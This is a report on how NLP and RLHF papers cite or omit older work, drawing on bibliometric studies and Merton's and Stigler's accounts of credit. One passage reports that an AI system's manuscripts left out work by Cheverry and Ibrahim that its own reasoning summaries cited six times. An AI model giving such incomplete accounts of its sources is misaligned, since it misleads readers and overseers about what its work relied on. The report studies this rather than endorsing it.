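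Papers in this area often cite classics of statistics and game theory but leave out newer work from neighboring fields. The DPO paper cites Bradley and Terry's 1952 article but not RankNet, from 2005. The Chatbot Arena paper cites a 1967 model of ties but none of the translation competitions of the 2010s. Munos and colleagues cite von Neumann's 1928 theorem but not the 2015 paper by Dudík and colleagues that applied it to learning from comparisons. Research on forgetting in machine learning has mostly measured the age of the works that papers cite, rather than which works they omit.

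### How old the references are

The age of a citation is the citing paper's year minus the cited paper's year. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, calculated the age of citations for 71,568 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on natural language processing. The average age was about six years. About 62 percent of the cited papers had appeared in the five years before the citing paper, and about 17 percent were more than ten years old.

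The share of references at least ten years old climbed to about 30 percent in 2014, then fell to about 17.5 percent by 2021. Singh and colleagues attribute the decline largely to the rise of neural networks and the surge in papers that came with it. But reference lists also grew by 42 percent over those seven years. If a typical paper had 20 references in 2014, about six were old. By 2021 it would have had 28, about five of them old. Most of the fall therefore came from adding recent references rather than dropping old ones.

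*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compares NLP with other fields, using about 300,000 papers posted between 2013 and 2022 on arXiv, a public preprint server. The papers cover 15 subfields, and Nguyen and Eger looked up their references in the Semantic Scholar database. The table gives the average age of references, in years, for six of the subfields.

| Subfield | 2013 | 2022 |
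|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| NLP | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 |

Across the first four rows, the average fell from above 12 years to below 7. The artificial intelligence subfield accounts for much of that drop. Its average fell by more than five years between 2013 and 2014 alone, while its number of papers halved, so the 2013 figure may reflect an unusual batch. The combined average for the other three subfields fell from about 10.5 years to 6.6.

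Nguyen and Eger doubt that this is a bias. In a field that grows quickly, most of the literature is recent, so references get younger even if authors read as widely as before. A simple model supports them. If authors pick references at random from everything their field has published, the average reference is 10 years old when output grows by 10 percent a year and 5 years old when it grows by 20 percent. Submissions to the main ACL conference rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, or about 20 percent a year. NLP's average of 6.2 years could arise without any preference for new work, though the model assumes that growth has always been this fast.

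Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Citation Amnesia*. They sampled 1 percent of the papers in each of 20 fields from a database of about 240 million, covering 1980 to 2023. By their count, citation of older work in NLP had fallen 12.8 percent from its peak around 2015, and in machine learning it had fallen 5.5 percent. When they controlled for growth by dividing the average citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers, NLP's decline was still 10.4 percent.

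That correction is hard to accept because growth lowers the average age. Correcting for growth should therefore raise a booming field's figure, but dividing by a larger number lowers it further. In the random model, the age depends on how fast the literature grows, not on its size. Wahle and colleagues have better evidence from fields without a comparable boom. Citations to older work fell from their peaks by 4.6 percent in linguistics and 2.8 percent in mathematics, which suggests that something besides growth is involved.

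The studies agree on the direction of the trend in NLP but report different figures. Wahle and colleagues report an average citation age of 9.4 years, while Singh and colleagues report 6.0. For 2021, Nguyen and Eger report that 3.7 percent of NLP references were at least ten years old, less than a quarter of the figure from the ACL Anthology. When they checked a sample by hand, they found that Semantic Scholar had missed some references and misassigned others, with more errors for older publications.

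### Newer counts, and reward models in particular

Many landmark papers on RLHF came from companies, so it matters whether industry cites differently. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and identified funders mainly from the acknowledgments. For 2018 to 2022, the average reference was 4.79 years old in industry-funded papers and 5.03 years old in unfunded ones, a three-month difference that is too small to explain much.

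In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) found that 2025 papers on reward models cited work that was 3.6 years old on average. The figure was 5.0 years for papers on evaluation metrics, which also score generated text but are used to test systems rather than train them. Modern reward modeling is a young subject, so Nguyen and Eger's objection applies especially strongly here.

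The most recent figures are lower still. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,746 NLP conference papers from 2025. Human authors' citations averaged 2.3 years old when they contrasted a paper with earlier work and 3.1 years old when they only mentioned it as background. The older studies matched and averaged citations differently, which accounts for part of the drop from six years.

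### What an average cannot show

These numbers cannot show that a particular paper left out something it should have cited. Singh and colleagues define citational amnesia as a failure to cite enough good, relevant past work, but say they cannot measure it because only an expert can judge what is relevant or good. They also did not study why authors omit older papers.

Suppose the DPO paper's 51 references had averaged four years old. Adding the RankNet paper would have raised the average to about 4.3 years, while adding Zermelo's 1929 paper instead would have raised it to 5.7 without pointing readers to any work on web search. A reference list can look historically rich and still omit a whole field, as happened in several rows of the table.

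A reference list can also omit work that the authors knew. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematics manuscripts that an AI system had written, together with summaries of the system's reasoning. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) compares the two. In one case, the summary cites work by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the manuscript never mentions it. The InstructGPT team is a similar human case, since several of its members had co-written the 2020 paper that acknowledged learning to rank.

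### Merton's and Stigler's accounts

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. The KL penalty was not an independent discovery, because Ziegler and colleagues say whom they followed. The best candidate in the table for independent discovery is the mixture that no response beats, which Dudík and colleagues called new half a century after Kreweras proposed it. DPO's rearranged equation may be another, though its inventors worked close enough to control theory that they could have picked up the idea without citing it.

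Merton also described *obliteration by incorporation*, in which an idea becomes so widely accepted that people stop citing its source. Few physicists cite Newton when they use his laws. The pairwise loss was partly and briefly obliterated in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI used it in 2021 and 2022 without citing the statisticians Bradley and Terry, but the Sparrow and DPO papers named them again.

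Merton's term "obliteration" fits the KL penalty less well, because it applies when a field fully absorbs an idea and then forgets its source. RLHF developers adopted the formula without much of the theory behind it, so in 2022 Korbak and colleagues had to explain again that the penalty amounts to Bayesian inference. Merton's *palimpsestic syndrome*, in which people credit an idea to a recent author who passed it on, is closer to what happened to both the KL penalty and the pairwise loss in the InstructGPT paper.

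The statistician Stephen Stigler proposed in 1980 that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He named the law after himself but credited it to Merton, so that the law would apply to itself. It fits the names in this literature well. Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry model 23 years before Bradley and Terry did. Cox published the Plackett–Luce formula for survival times three years before Plackett published it for rankings, although Luce deserves his half of the name. Nash learning seeks an equilibrium in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann proved in 1928, the year Nash was born, that such equilibria exist. Thurstone's 1927 model may be an exception, since the research for this report turned up no earlier version.

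Stigler's law is about names, and most techniques in the table are not named after anyone. But names still affect which work later readers find. Someone who looks up the Bradley–Terry model will easily find the 1952 paper and may not look for earlier work.

### Why authors leave sources out

Separate literatures explain more rows in the table than any other cause. Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers a year on reward models and on evaluation metrics from 2021 to 2025 and sorted their citations by keyword. Almost 40 percent of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on rewards and reinforcement learning, and fewer than 10 percent crossed between the two fields. The keywords are crude, and Gehrmann advises caution with the exact figures.

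Gehrmann demonstrated a practical drawback of this separation using a multilingual benchmark for reward models. Its creators had concluded that judging difficult translations would need more sophisticated mechanisms, but they hadn't tested any metric designed for translation. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022. On difficult translations from English to Chinese, it picked the better one 86 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o. It did much worse than GPT-4o on translations into English, so it doesn't solve the whole problem, but the benchmark should have included it as a baseline.

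Even a researcher who searches for earlier work can miss it, because fields use different terms. The mixture in the last row of the table has different names in voting theory, in research on dueling bandits and at DeepMind. *Same Problem, Different Field* (2026) points out that some tools for finding related papers learn to place papers close together if they cite each other, so two fields that don't cite each other end up far apart. A researcher who relies on these tools will mostly find work that colleagues already cite.

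Most of the rest happens because researchers cite the nearest paper. InstructGPT's developers cited the 2017 paper for their loss, and the Cohere researchers who revived REINFORCE credited its leave-one-out baseline to a 2019 paper whose authors trace it to 2016. The nearest paper is sometimes the researchers' own. Among citations where they could trace the social connection between authors, Yixuan Liu and colleagues found that 7 to 10 percent went to the citing authors' own work or that of direct collaborators. The share was highest for citations that supported the citing authors' claims.

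Search technology reinforces the habit. According to *The machine use of human beings* (2026), web search, recommendation engines and language models all favor restatements of an idea over the original. Search engines rank a document by the links that point to it, and language models learn a claim in proportion to how often it appears in their training text. So a popular 2017 paper comes up before an obscure one from 2010.

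Some formulas may also seem too simple to need a source. Ziegler and colleagues gave the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty without a citation. The omission is easy to excuse, since anyone who knows calculus can derive the formula in a few lines. But the DPO paper credits four earlier works for it, so whether authors cite a simple result also depends on their habits.

Haste alone is the weakest of the usual explanations. Authors in a hurry should neglect old work in general, but these authors cited papers from 1928, 1952 and 1967. Lack of space is not a good excuse either, since NLP conferences began allowing extra pages for references in 2008 and later removed the limit. Haste probably matters mainly when earlier work is hard to find. Looking up a famous paper takes a minute, but finding out whether control theorists have solved a problem under another name can take weeks.

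### The case for reinventing

Reinvention can make sense if finding an ancestor takes weeks and deriving the formula takes an afternoon. A second derivation also checks the first, and it can reveal a use that the original authors had no reason to consider. Dvijotham and Todorov wanted to infer the costs behind observed behavior, while Rafailov and colleagues used nearly the same rearrangement to get a loss for training a language model.

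Wahle and colleagues accept that forgetting some older work makes room for new ideas, but warn that forgetting too much leads to needless reinvention. Nguyen and Eger give an example where moving on was right. BLEU and ROUGE, two word-overlap metrics from the early 2000s, dominated the evaluation of generated text for well over a decade, until much better learned metrics replaced them within a few years. Papers in that area therefore cite newer work partly because the field has progressed.

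This defense works better for formulas than for practical knowledge. Nobody can derive on paper how many human judgments it takes to tell two similar translation systems apart, or which pairs are worth comparing. Translation researchers learned this from years of competitions, and a newcomer who doesn't know that work has to collect new data to learn it again.

### Histories, textbooks and other repairs

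Later writers have identified some of the uncited origins. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick's 2023 history traces the idea of optimizing preferences back through economics, philosophy and control theory, and distinguishes costs, rewards and preferences, which the technical papers tend to merge. It covers concepts more than formulas. It explains why a single number may poorly represent what somebody wants, but readers need other sources to find out where a given loss function came from.

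Lambert's 2026 textbook is more useful for methods. It sets old and new reinforcement-learning algorithms side by side, so a student can see that the newer ones are variations on REINFORCE. Its account of RLHF's origins starts with experiments in which people trained simple software agents by giving feedback, then moves through the 2017 paper to language models. It omits web search and machine translation. The history in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey also omits translation.

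*Foundations of Large Language Models* fills part of the gap by listing ranking methods. A student who learns reward modeling from it will at least know that search engineers worked on the problem. None of these works appears to cover search, translation, control theory and voting theory together.

Free web tools can help a little. Singh and colleagues and Wahle and colleagues each built one that shows an author how old a paper's references are. The later tool also shows which fields the references come from, which is more useful to someone writing about reward models.

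Asking language models for missing citations is a less certain remedy. Yixuan Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from the 1,746 conference papers and asked six models, none of them a leading model of 2026, to suggest real papers for the gaps. For citations that contrast with earlier work, the models suggested papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those the human authors had cited. But they favored famous papers, especially when supporting a claim, and between 18 and 60 percent of their suggestions matched no record in a large database, compared with 13 percent of the human citations. A model with these tendencies might well restore Bradley and Terry to a reference list, but it is much less likely to suggest Dvijotham and Todorov.
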